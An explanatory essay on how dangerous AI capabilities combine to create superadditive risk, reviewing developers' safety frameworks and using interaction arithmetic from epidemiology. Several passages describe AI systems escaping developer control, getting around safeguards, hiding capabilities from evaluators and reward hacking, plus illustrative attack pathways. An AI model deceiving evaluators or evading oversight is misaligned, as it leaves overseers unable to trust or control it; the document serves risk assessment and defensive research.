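# Interaction effects between dangerous AI capabilities and how to evaluate them in combination

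## Dangerous capabilities and how they are tested one domain at a time

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute substantially to severe harm, whoever directs the system. The companies that build the most advanced AI models test for these capabilities before releasing a model, as do independent testers. They mostly test one kind at a time. For example, breaking into computers and biological weapons have separate sets of tests, each with its own result. However, a single attack may draw on several of these capabilities.

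Four of the abilities are familiar from ordinary life. Planning means working out the steps toward a goal and changing them when something goes wrong, as people do when they move house and the van turns out to be too small. Persuasion means changing what others believe or do, as charity fundraisers try to do when they go door to door. Hacking means getting into computer systems without permission, and trying a stolen password on a stranger's email account is a crude form of it. Weapons knowledge means understanding how dangerous materials can cause harm, and its mildest form is knowing which cleaning products not to mix. Developers can't simply leave these abilities out, because all four also have honest uses. For example, a good assistant needs to plan well, and companies pay security firms to hack their networks and find weaknesses before attackers do.

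### From a test score to a release decision

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The cheapest kind to run is a set of exam questions that a program marks. A more realistic kind gives the model tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, and lets it work through many steps by itself. An AI model working this way is called an agent. A hacking test for an agent might give it a practice network and an instruction to break in. A single-domain evaluation tests one kind of dangerous capability while the others are absent, forbidden or unmeasured.

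Some evaluations test people as well as the model. They measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises an actor's chance of success compared with using only the tools the actor already has. Researchers give two groups of novices the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the success rates. For example, if 10% succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

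How dangerous a model looks in a test depends on what the comparison group may use, and developers choose differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks, sets the baseline for help with biological and chemical weapons at the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the baseline for newly designed weapons at a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous because the comparison group already has more help.

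Developers rarely begin with anything as slow as an uplift study. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three approaches that require progressively more resources, roughly speaking. A developer can first compare the new model with an older one that it already judged safe. If the new model is weaker across the board, little more testing may be needed. If it is stronger, the developer can test whether it removes a bottleneck, the step that most limits an attacker's chance of succeeding. For instance, if experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, the developer tests whether the model supplies that skill. If no bottleneck is left, the developer can simulate a long stretch of the attack from end to end, with and without the model.

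To decide what a result means for release, developers compare it with a capability threshold, a level of ability that they write down in advance and tie to stronger safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal policy, in which safeguards must reach a set level once a measurable sign of risk reaches a matching one, and development or deployment should pause if they can't. The published policies fall well short of that ideal. The researchers scored twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

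OpenAI's version of the rule has two levels. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model reaches Critical when it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI then also wants safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

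Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, OpenAI explains that its routine tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. To decide that, the company also consults outside experts and runs slower tests. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this evidence, along with a security incident that summer, had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containing models during training. An uncertain result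 from one domain therefore affected how the company trained its models.

### The list of nine

Much of this practice follows a plan published in 2023 by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) sets out a general scheme for using evaluations in decisions about training, release and security, and lists what to look for. It covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political and social disruption. The paper reports that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread by themselves.

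The list has nine entries:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development, meaning the ability to build new AI systems or adapt existing ones
- situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of whether someone is testing it
- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to escape its developer's control, earn money and run further AI systems on rented computers

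Shevlane and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive, and its entries overlap. Self-proliferation, for example, is one row of the table but combines hacking, persuasion and planning. In their description, a model might escape through a software vulnerability or by persuading an engineer, and it would then have to keep itself funded.

They say little about combinations in general. They expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and they ask for further research into which combinations would be worst. They offer no ranking or data, so this was an informed expectation, not a finding. They also point out that the model needn't have every capability itself, which complicates every later attempt to score a combination. A user can supply a missing skill, as when a persuasive criminal uses a model that persuades badly, or get it from other people or AI systems.

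Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile as a whole would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses the model or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. They leave whether it would actually cause such harm to tests of propensity (how readily a system takes a given kind of action when it is able to). But they give no method for deciding when a profile is "enough". The qualities they want in a set of evaluations include coverage of many attack scenarios and tests both with and without extra tools, but not joint tests of two capabilities.

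### What the developers' frameworks track

The companies turned the scheme into written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary policy and a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) explained that its compliance document, from May 2026, covers California's transparency law for advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic announced its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, shortly before the Californian law took effect.

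The four documents treat the four capabilities very differently.

| Document | Hacking | Weapons knowledge | Persuasion | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | High and Critical thresholds | High and Critical thresholds, biological and chemical only | Outside the framework | Research category without a threshold |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Three tiers | Three tiers | Named, but without tiers | Part of the tiers for loss of control |
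| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | No threshold | Two thresholds, chemical and biological | No threshold | Part of the threshold for misaligned systems |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework* | Tiers | Tiers | Not listed | Not listed separately |

Weapons knowledge is the only column with a threshold or tier in every row. Anthropic's voluntary policy has none for hacking, which the company covers in its compliance document instead. The voluntary policy's other two thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them and AI that could automate research and development.

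The treatment of persuasion has changed the most. OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked it as a separate category, but version 2 dropped it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A year later, persuasion returned in the compliance document as "harmful manipulation", probably because of the European code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on that code, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer must always assess. Still, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it.

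The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added harmful manipulation as a risk category, according to Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment*. That article is a weak source because it credits the framework to OpenAI, while METR lists it as Google DeepMind's. The Frontier Model Forum's survey, which includes Google's framework, is a better source on weapons and hacking. It describes both, along with automated AI research, as typical targets of the industry's assessments. It does not list long-horizon planning as a separate typical target.

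Developers still track persuasion, but unevenly, and they define it fairly narrowly. OpenAI's compliance document gives influence operations and election interference as its examples. Persuasion also includes social engineering, such as talking an employee into handing over a password, which may matter more when capabilities are combined. OpenAI's voluntary framework includes social engineering in a research category called long-range autonomy, defined as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction and with successful social engineering where needed. This definition combines planning, hacking and persuasion. OpenAI warns that hacking ability "in conjunction with" this autonomy could let a model get around OpenAI's own safeguards, weakening the company's control over every other risk.

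OpenAI has set no threshold for long-range autonomy. In the meantime, it asks for a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour whenever a model reaches High or Critical in one of the tracked domains, so the trigger still comes from a single domain. This follows from OpenAI's criterion that a tracked category must have a plausible route to severe harm within its own capability area. An ability that matters mostly for what it adds to another will have trouble qualifying.

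Anthropic's policy leaves more room for considering threats together, at least as written. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses each threat and then the overall risk. The policy doesn't specify how to combine the separate assessments into the overall one.

### Results hazard by hazard

Outside testers report in much the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026, sorted into nine risk areas. Three of the headline results for two models released that November look like this:

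| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Lower is better in every column, but the columns measure different things. The chemical and biological figures are the chance that one attempt to get past the model's safeguards succeeds. They are weak evidence of what the model knows, because a model with expert knowledge and strong safeguards would score well. Reward hacking means cheating at an ordinary task, not breaking into computers. Its figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

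Adding up a row would give Astra 5.1 and Neon 19.9, but these totals would be meaningless because the results are in different units. Testers could solve this problem if they could express each result as an increase in the chance of a serious attack, with one amount for a model's hacking ability and another for its skill at persuasion. Someone would still have to find out whether a model with both abilities raises the chance by the sum of the two amounts, by less, or by more (a superadditive risk).

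## What superadditive risk means and how to calculate it

Let R be the probability that a given actor causes a given harm within a given time. The AI system that the actor uses may have dangerous capability A, dangerous capability B, both or neither, and R has a value for each of these four cases. The interaction effect, I, compares them:

I = R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

If I is positive, the risk is superadditive, meaning A and B together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone. If I is negative, the risk is subadditive. If I is zero, the risk they add together equals that sum.

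The last term corrects for double counting, because all four probabilities include attacks that would succeed without either capability. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% with neither capability, 3% with A, 4% with B and 6% with both. A adds 2 percentage points, B adds 3, and the two together add 5, so I is zero. Comparing 6% with the sum of 3% and 4% could make the risk look subadditive, but that sum counts the 1% baseline twice.

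Epidemiologists use the same formula to ask whether two causes of a disease do more harm together. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate it with the risk of lung cancer from smoking and asbestos. Per 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Smokers | 9.5 | 45.0 |

Smoking alone adds 8.4 cases per 1,000 and asbestos alone adds 5.6, for a sum of 14.0. Both together add 43.9 compared with exposure to neither, so I is 29.9 cases per 1,000, about two thirds of the joint effect.

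AI capabilities come in degrees, so "having A" must mean a specific improvement, such as a rise from 20% to 80% in the success rate on some step of an attack. VanderWeele and Knol warn that when causes come in degrees, the size and even the sign of the interaction can depend on which levels one compares. To be checkable, a claim that hacking and persuasion are superadditive must therefore specify an actor, a harm and two levels of each capability.

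It helps to think of I as a count of attempts. Some attempts at an attack would succeed only if the attacker had both capabilities. Others would fail with neither but succeed with either one. As long as no capability ever spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked, I is the share of attempts that need both minus the share for which either is enough. (Attempts of the "either is enough" kind pull I down because they count once in A's separate effect and again in B's.)

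That condition is restrictive. VanderWeele and Knol find it plausible for smoking, which presumably never prevents lung cancer, but not for alcohol and stroke, since alcohol may protect some people. AI capabilities can also backfire. For example, a clumsy lie might alert a victim who would otherwise not have noticed the break-in.

### When every step is necessary

If an attack has several steps that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones have succeeded. Without that condition, the product would be wrong if some steps tend to fail together.

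Take four steps, each with a 0.2 chance of success. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or about once in 600 attempts. Now suppose an AI system raises some of the steps to 0.8:

| Steps raised to 0.8 | Chance that the attack succeeds | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016 | |
| One | 0.0064 | 0.0048 |
| Two | 0.0256 | 0.0192 |
| Three | 0.1024 | 0.0768 |
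| Four | 0.4096 | 0.3072 |

Raising any one step alone adds 0.0048, so the four separate gains sum to 0.0192. Raising all four together adds 0.408, about 21 times as much.

How much risk we attribute to each capability depends heavily on the order in which they improve. The same improvement adds 64 times as much risk if it comes last than if it comes first, even though the four steps are identical. We therefore can't assign a fixed share of the 0.408 to any one capability. We can only say how much a capability adds given what the attacker already has.

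For two capabilities that each raise one step of such a chain, the interaction has a simple form:

I = (rise in A's step) × (rise in B's step) × (product of all the other steps)

This can't be negative if both capabilities help, but it can be tiny, and its size depends on the steps that neither capability affects. With the other two steps at 0.2 each, I is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.0144. With them at 0.8 each, I is 0.2304, sixteen times larger. If one of those steps is impossible for this actor, I is zero, however good the AI system is at the rest.

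Reliability engineers use the same arithmetic for machines that fail when any single part fails. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, a 2021 paper on which parts of a system matter most, takes three parts with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. Together they work with probability 0.903, and a small improvement to the least reliable part helps the most. The choice of part matters little here because all three are reliable. It matters much more in an attack where one step succeeds with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, which is why developers look for bottlenecks. Adding 0.1 to the weak step doubles the chance of success, from 0.09 to 0.18, while adding 0.1 to the strong one only raises it to 0.10.

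The extreme version is a weakest-link attack, in which the chance of success is the lowest of the steps' chances, not their product. This happens when a single factor determines whether each step succeeds. For example, targets might differ only in how careful they are, and any target careless enough to fall to the attacker's worst skill might also fall to all the others.

If both steps start at 0.2, raising only one to 0.8 changes nothing, because the other still limits the attack to 0.2. Raising both takes the attack to 0.8. The separate gains are zero and the joint gain is 0.6, so I is 0.6. If the steps start at 0.2 and 0.5 instead, raising the weaker one to 0.8 takes the attack only to 0.5, because the other step then limits it. That is a gain of 0.3, and raising the stronger step alone still gains nothing, so I is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

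### When there are two routes to the same harm

An attacker may instead have two routes and need only one to work. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is x + y − xy, where x and y are the routes' separate chances of working. *Computing subsignatures of systems with exchangeable component lifetimes* (2014) gives this as the standard formula for two machine parts that can stand in for each other. The formula subtracts xy because x + y counts the cases in which both routes work twice over.

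Suppose an attacker has two independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, and needs only one to work. The attacker's overall chance of success is 0.19. If an AI system raises the chance for one route to 0.6, the overall chance becomes 0.64, a gain of 0.45. Raising both routes to 0.6 makes it 0.84, a gain of 0.65. This is less than the sum of the two separate gains, 0.90, so the effect is subadditive, with I = 0.65 − 0.90 = −0.25.

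Using the same two abilities and the same improvements in a chain gives the opposite answer:

| | Neither raised | One raised | Both raised | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps necessary | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 | +0.25 |
| Either step enough | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.84 | −0.25 |

The two interactions are the same size because both come from the same quarter of attempts, those in which each improvement turns a failure into a success on its own step. These attempts need both capabilities to succeed when both steps are necessary, but either capability alone is sufficient when one step is enough.

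The table also shows that a superadditive risk isn't necessarily a larger one. The attacker with two routes is more likely to succeed in all three cases, even when both abilities are raised (0.84 against 0.36). The sign of I describes how risk grows as capabilities accumulate, not how large it is. An attack with many independent routes could be subadditive throughout and still pose the greater risk.

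Whether an attack needs every skill or just one of several also affects where a defender should look. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) ranks the parts of a system by how much information each part's state gives about whether the whole system works. The weaker of two parts ranks at least as high as the stronger when every part is necessary, but the stronger ranks at least as high when any one part is enough. By the same reasoning, a defender should pay most attention to the attacker's weakest skill when the attack needs every skill, and to the attacker's best route when any one route is enough.

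### Adding or multiplying

The four-step chain is superadditive only if we measure risk as a probability. Raising one step from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the attacker's chance of success by four, whatever the other steps are, so raising all four multiplies it by 256, from 0.0016 to 0.4096. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the four contributions add up exactly and there is no interaction. One analyst could correctly report that each capability quadruples the risk with no synergy, and another could correctly report that the joint gain is 21 times the sum of the individual gains.

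An interaction can be positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. In the lung cancer data, smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone multiplies it by 6.1, so the product of the two ratios predicts about 53 times the risk for people exposed to both. The actual figure is 40.9, which is lower than the product, although the effect is still superadditive in cases per 1,000.

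VanderWeele and Knol point out that whenever two causes both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. So learning only that two capabilities "interact" tells us little more than that both matter. The exceptions are interactions in which one cause's effect disappears or changes direction depending on the other, and these appear on both scales. For example, some genetic variants seem to raise the risk of lung cancer in smokers but have no effect in non-smokers. The equivalent for AI would be a capability that is useless to an attacker by itself but dangerous when combined with another.

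Epidemiologists generally recommend the additive scale for decisions because it shows how many people are affected. Suppose a city can afford to remove asbestos from only some homes. According to the table above, removing it from smokers' homes would prevent 35.5 cases per 1,000 people, against 5.6 in non-smokers' homes. Ratios would wrongly favor non-smokers' homes, since asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 in non-smokers and only 4.7 in smokers. Similarly, a developer deciding which AI safeguard to build first needs to know how many attacks each would prevent, which is calculated from a difference in probability, not a ratio.

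In 2007, the STROBE statement, a widely used guideline for reporting medical studies, described a "consensus" in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions (quoted in Thompson and Zhao, 2020, *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*). But VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals in which 61% assessed some kind of interaction and only one reported an additive measure. They think this is mostly because standard statistical software produces the multiplicative measure automatically.

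One argument for ratios, though, is that pooled medical studies tend to agree with each other somewhat more when they report ratios than when they report differences. VanderWeele and Knol aren't sure whether this reflects biology or just statistical power. If the same held for AI, "this model triples a novice's chance of success" might carry over from a laboratory to real attackers better than "this model adds ten percentage points". It's probably best to measure both. Knol and VanderWeele (2012) recommended this to epidemiologists in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, and supplied template tables. Publishing all four values of R is safest, because anybody can then calculate either measure.

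Often nobody knows R(neither). Estimates of the yearly chance of, say, a catastrophic cyberattack are very rough. Ratios are enough to find the sign of I even then. Dividing the formula by R(neither) gives what epidemiologists call the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI, which Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) write as follows:

RERI = RR(AB) − RR(A) − RR(B) + 1

The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is RR(both causes) − RR(first only) − RR(second only) + 1, where RR is the risk in each case divided by the risk with neither cause. For two steps of the four-step chain, RERI is 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9. This is positive, so the risk is superadditive, whether the baseline is one in a hundred or one in a million. But RERI doesn't measure the absolute size of the interaction, which might be too small to worry about if the baseline is one in a million.

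Ratios also help separate two cases that people easily confuse. In one, A and B each improve a different necessary step. In the other, A makes the system better at B's step. VanderWeele and Knol give an example of the first case. A disease develops only if two independent stages both occur, each with a 1% chance. One cause raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk is 0.01% with neither cause, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both, so I is positive even though neither cause affects the other's stage. Two capabilities can therefore be superadditive without strengthening each other.

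If one capability does strengthen the other, the joint risk will exceed what the product of the separate ratios predicts. In the two-step chain from before, one improvement gives a chance of 0.06 and both give 0.36. If having A also raises the success rate of B's improved step from 0.6 to 0.9, the joint chance becomes 0.54, one and a half times the predicted value. An excess like this suggests that one capability is helping the other but doesn't prove it, because many different mechanisms can produce the same four numbers.

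### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Cosimo Spera, of the company Minerva CQ, expressed the yes-or-no version of a necessary chain mathematically in a preprint of early 2026 and restated it in a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026). He represents each capability as a node in a diagram called a capability hypergraph. An arrow in a hypergraph can start from several nodes at once, and it is available only if all of them are present. Nodes that represent harmful outcomes are marked as forbidden. To check a set of capabilities, one follows every available arrow, adds the nodes it leads to, and repeats this until no new nodes appear. The set is safe if none of the resulting nodes is forbidden.

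Spera's proof that two safe sets can form an unsafe one needs only three nodes, u1, u2 and f. Node f is forbidden, and a single arrow leads from u1 and u2 together to f.

1. The set containing only u1 is safe, because the arrow also needs u2.
2. The set containing only u2 is safe, because the arrow also needs u1.
3. The set containing both is unsafe, because the arrow now works and leads to f.

In the interaction formula, R is 1 when the set reaches f and 0 when it doesn't. R(AB) is therefore 1, the other three values are 0, and I is 1, its largest possible value.

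The result is correct and elementary. Household cleaners that are safe separately can be dangerous when mixed. Spera calls the link between such arrows and "if a and b, then c" rules in logic classical, and Wang, Qian and colleagues note in *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) that McCullough had already shown in computer security that connecting two systems can destroy a security property that each has alone. The proof establishes that if any harm needs two parts, checking the parts separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for programs. In one of its cases, no agent runs a dangerous program by itself, but one agent's output becomes another's input, and the two computations together amount to that program.

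Other parts of Spera's first preprint need more caution. It is the work of a single author at a company, and one of its theorems is wrong. In Theorem 8.4, Spera claims that adding a capability to a larger set never brings more new nodes within reach than adding it to a smaller one (diminishing returns). The three-node example refutes this. On its own, u1 brings one node within reach (itself), and so does u2. Together they bring three, because f also becomes reachable. Adding u2 to the empty set therefore gains one node, while adding it after u1 gains two.

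Theorem 8.4 would make superadditive growth in the number of reachable nodes impossible, even though the paper is about dangerous combinations. The theorem fails, and so does a guarantee that Spera derives from it for a shortcut method of choosing which capabilities to add. The proof about safe and unsafe sets doesn't rely on the theorem, so it still holds.

A proof that something can happen also doesn't establish how often it does. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases among "skills", add-ons that let AI agents do new things. They examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 skills that had each passed a safety check. An automatic scanner flagged a pair if the two skills together supplied one of ten forbidden combinations, such as reading private files and sending data over the internet. It flagged 22% of the pairs. People then audited a sample of 200 flagged combinations, and the researchers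 estimated from this that only about 18% of the scanner's hits were real risks. That comes to roughly 4% of all pairs, under a further assumption about how the hits overlap.

Even when a combination of skills posed a real risk in theory, it didn't determine what an AI agent would do. Wang and colleagues kept a harmful request fixed and varied only which skills the agent had installed. The agent complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. Different models given the same skills and request ranged from carrying out the harmful steps to refusing. The combination of skills determined what the agent could do, but the model's propensity to comply had more effect on what it did, so a full estimate of R has to include both.

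Spera's diagram also shows that the sign of an interaction depends on how the arrows connect the capabilities to the harm. If the same three nodes have two ordinary arrows, from u1 to f and from u2 to f, instead of the joint arrow, either capability alone is enough for the harm. R is then 1 with either capability or both, and 0 with neither, so I is −1.

Real attacks mix the two patterns, so a single ability can be superadditive with one partner and subadditive with another. For example, a burglar might get into a house either by picking the lock or by talking the owner into opening the door, and must then crack a safe. Suppose each of the three skills has a 0.1 chance of success, and training can raise any of them to 0.6. Lock-picking and safe-cracking are superadditive, with I = +0.225, because the burglar has to get in and also open the safe. Lock-picking and smooth talk are subadditive,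 with I = −0.025, because the burglar needs only one way in. Superadditivity depends on the threat pathway, so lock-picking is not superadditive in itself, and neither is hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons knowledge. To tell whether two abilities are superadditive, an analyst has to know which steps in the pathway are necessary and which are alternatives.

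## How planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons knowledge strengthen or replace one another

In most of the six possible pairs of planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons knowledge, the two capabilities tend to strengthen each other. Hacking and persuasion can also replace each other, depending on the attack. The main works on the subject, from 2025 and 2026, use examples to suggest how one capability might help another. They cite some measurements of single capabilities but don't measure an interaction between two dangerous ones.

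### How planning raises the value of the other skills

A plan does no harm until someone carries it out, so planning adds nothing for an attacker who has no other skills. An attacker with other skills can use good planning to put the steps in a workable order, choose between routes and carry on when a step fails. For example, if an AI agent steals a password that turns out to have expired, a poor planner might keep trying it, while a good one would look for another account or another way in.

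Recovering from failure can make a big difference. Suppose good planning lets an agent try three independent ways of completing a step instead of one, and nobody notices the failures:

| Chance that one try works | Chance that at least one of three works | Gain from planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

Planning that gives an agent three tries at a hacking step helps most when the agent is moderately good at that step. Extra tries add little if the agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Up to a success rate of about 0.4 per try, planning and hacking strengthen each other, because more hacking skill makes the extra tries more valuable. Above that rate, more skill makes the extra tries less valuable, so the two capabilities start to replace each other. The benefit of planning shrinks if failed tries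 alert the defender, or if all three tries fail for the same reason, such as the target having no weakness to find.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that long-term planning makes an AI system's other skills more dangerous. They expect any plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and slow, so they consider systems that can plan far ahead particularly dangerous and propose shortening a system's planning horizon as one way to make it safer. Their argument is about hypothetical future systems that might escape human control and are much more capable than the ones they could study.

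They judged at the time that AI systems could plan effectively over only a fairly small number of steps. On software tasks that took a few hours, Anthropic's Claude matched or beat good human programmers, but people were still better at longer tasks. That limit has since risen. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete by themselves was doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

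Planning helps persuasion in a similar way. People may refuse a stranger's request that they would grant a trusted acquaintance, and earning that trust takes time and patience. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that builds trust with someone before manipulating them, or that nudges a person who is already choosing between two options. A good planner also chooses whom to approach. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, influencing the leader may be enough, because the leader can then influence everyone below. But people talk to each other, so each additional conversation in a long campaign is another chance for somebody to become suspicious.

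How much an AI system's planning helps also depends on who is using it. A novice who couldn't organise an attack alone might gain a lot, while a criminal group with an experienced organiser would gain less, because the organiser and the AI system can do the same planning.

### When hacking and persuasion replace each other

An attacker who wants to read a company's email can exploit a flaw in its software or talk an employee into revealing a password. Hacking and persuasion are substitutes at this step because either is enough to get in.

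Hacking and persuasion become complements when an attack needs both working code and a person's consent. For example, volunteers maintain many widely used programs and review changes that strangers propose. To slip in a harmful change, an attacker has to write code that works and looks innocent, and also persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attack fails if the code is broken or the maintainer rejects it.

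The same two skills can be substitutes at one step of an attack and complements over the whole of it. Suppose a thief has to get into a company's email, by hacking or by persuasion, and then has to persuade a manager to approve a payment. Each skill works 10% of the time at each step, and an AI system could raise either one to 60%. The thief's overall chance of success is then:

| Skills improved | Chance of success |
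|---|---|
| Neither | 1.9% |
| Hacking only | 6.4% |
| Persuasion only | 38.4% |
| Both | 50.4% |

The interaction is +0.075, so the risk is superadditive. If getting into the email were enough, the interaction would be −0.25. The need for a manager's approval makes it positive, because an extra way into the email helps a thief more if the thief is good at getting the payment approved.

Hacking can also make persuasion more effective. An attacker who has broken into an email account can mention a real invoice, write from a colleague's address and copy the colleague's style. Bengio and colleagues add that a system with hacking skills could obtain blackmail material, or steal money from cryptocurrency wallets and use it to influence people. The impersonation fails if the recipient checks the request through another channel, such as a phone call, or if the company discovers the break-in and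 warns its staff.

Persuasion can also help with hacking, because people have access that software lacks. Someone might reveal a password, approve a login or connect a computer that is normally offline. But persuasion often carries a greater risk of exposure than hacking. A failed attempt to guess a password may leave only a line in a log, whereas a person who refuses a strange request may remember it and report it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some people are harder to persuade than others, so each attempt risks leaking part of the plan. Adding persuasion to an attack that would have worked through hacking alone could therefore make it fail.

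Researchers have measured persuasion and hacking skills separately. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4, released in 2023, was at least as persuasive as people, and other tests in which models scored well on basic hacking challenges. We can't infer from these results how much more dangerous a model becomes when it has both skills.

### What weapons knowledge needs from the other three

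Knowing how a weapon works has little effect without materials, skilled people and a way to avoid detection. Planning, persuasion and hacking can supply some of these, though not reliably.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk from a model with detailed weapons knowledge rises significantly if it can interact with a second model that can plan, reason or model the real world. Planning would turn a collection of facts into a sequence of tasks and help a user respond when something goes wrong, but it wouldn't provide the materials or the practical skill to carry out the tasks.

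Raman and colleagues also warn that testing models one at a time could understate the risk, since two models might each have half of a dangerous combination of capabilities. As evidence, they cite a 2024 result from Mangal and colleagues, in which a group of openly available models working together outperformed single, specially trained models on various tasks. That result measured how models help each other, but the tasks weren't attacks. Raman and colleagues support the claim about weapons only with examples.

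They suggest that persuasion could lower the barriers to carrying out an attack. They don't explain how, but the most likely explanation is that persuaded people can provide approval, supplies or physical labour. Bengio and colleagues argue that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, an AI system acting against human interests would have to rely on people for anything physical. Better robots would reduce this dependence, which makes robotics a substitute for persuasion. RAND, an American research institute, warns in a report on robotics that combining human-level AI with mobile, dexterous robots could create significant vulnerabilities, although it thinks the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh the risks.

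Persuasion makes it easier to find labour, but each recruit makes the project harder to hide because they might make a mistake or go to the police. Recruits with no laboratory experience still have to learn the work, and experienced ones may recognise what it is for.

Hacking could help by supplying money or unpublished information. It could also partly replace weapons knowledge if the attacker took control of existing dangerous equipment, because someone else would already have solved the technical problems. This route fails when the equipment isn't connected to a network or a person must approve its use.

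Weapons knowledge can also interact with hacking by making an attack more severe rather than more likely. Bengio and colleagues point out that skills such as hacking and deception make an AI system more likely to escape human control, while skills such as designing biological weapons increase the damage it could do afterwards. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. If one skill doubled the probability and the other doubled the number of deaths, expected deaths would quadruple, whereas adding the two separate increases would give only a tripling.

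Raman and colleagues describe how capabilities can also interact during testing. A model that can deceive its evaluators might hide its weapons knowledge, so that its developer releases it with weak safeguards. Deception would then raise the risk even if nobody used it in an attack.

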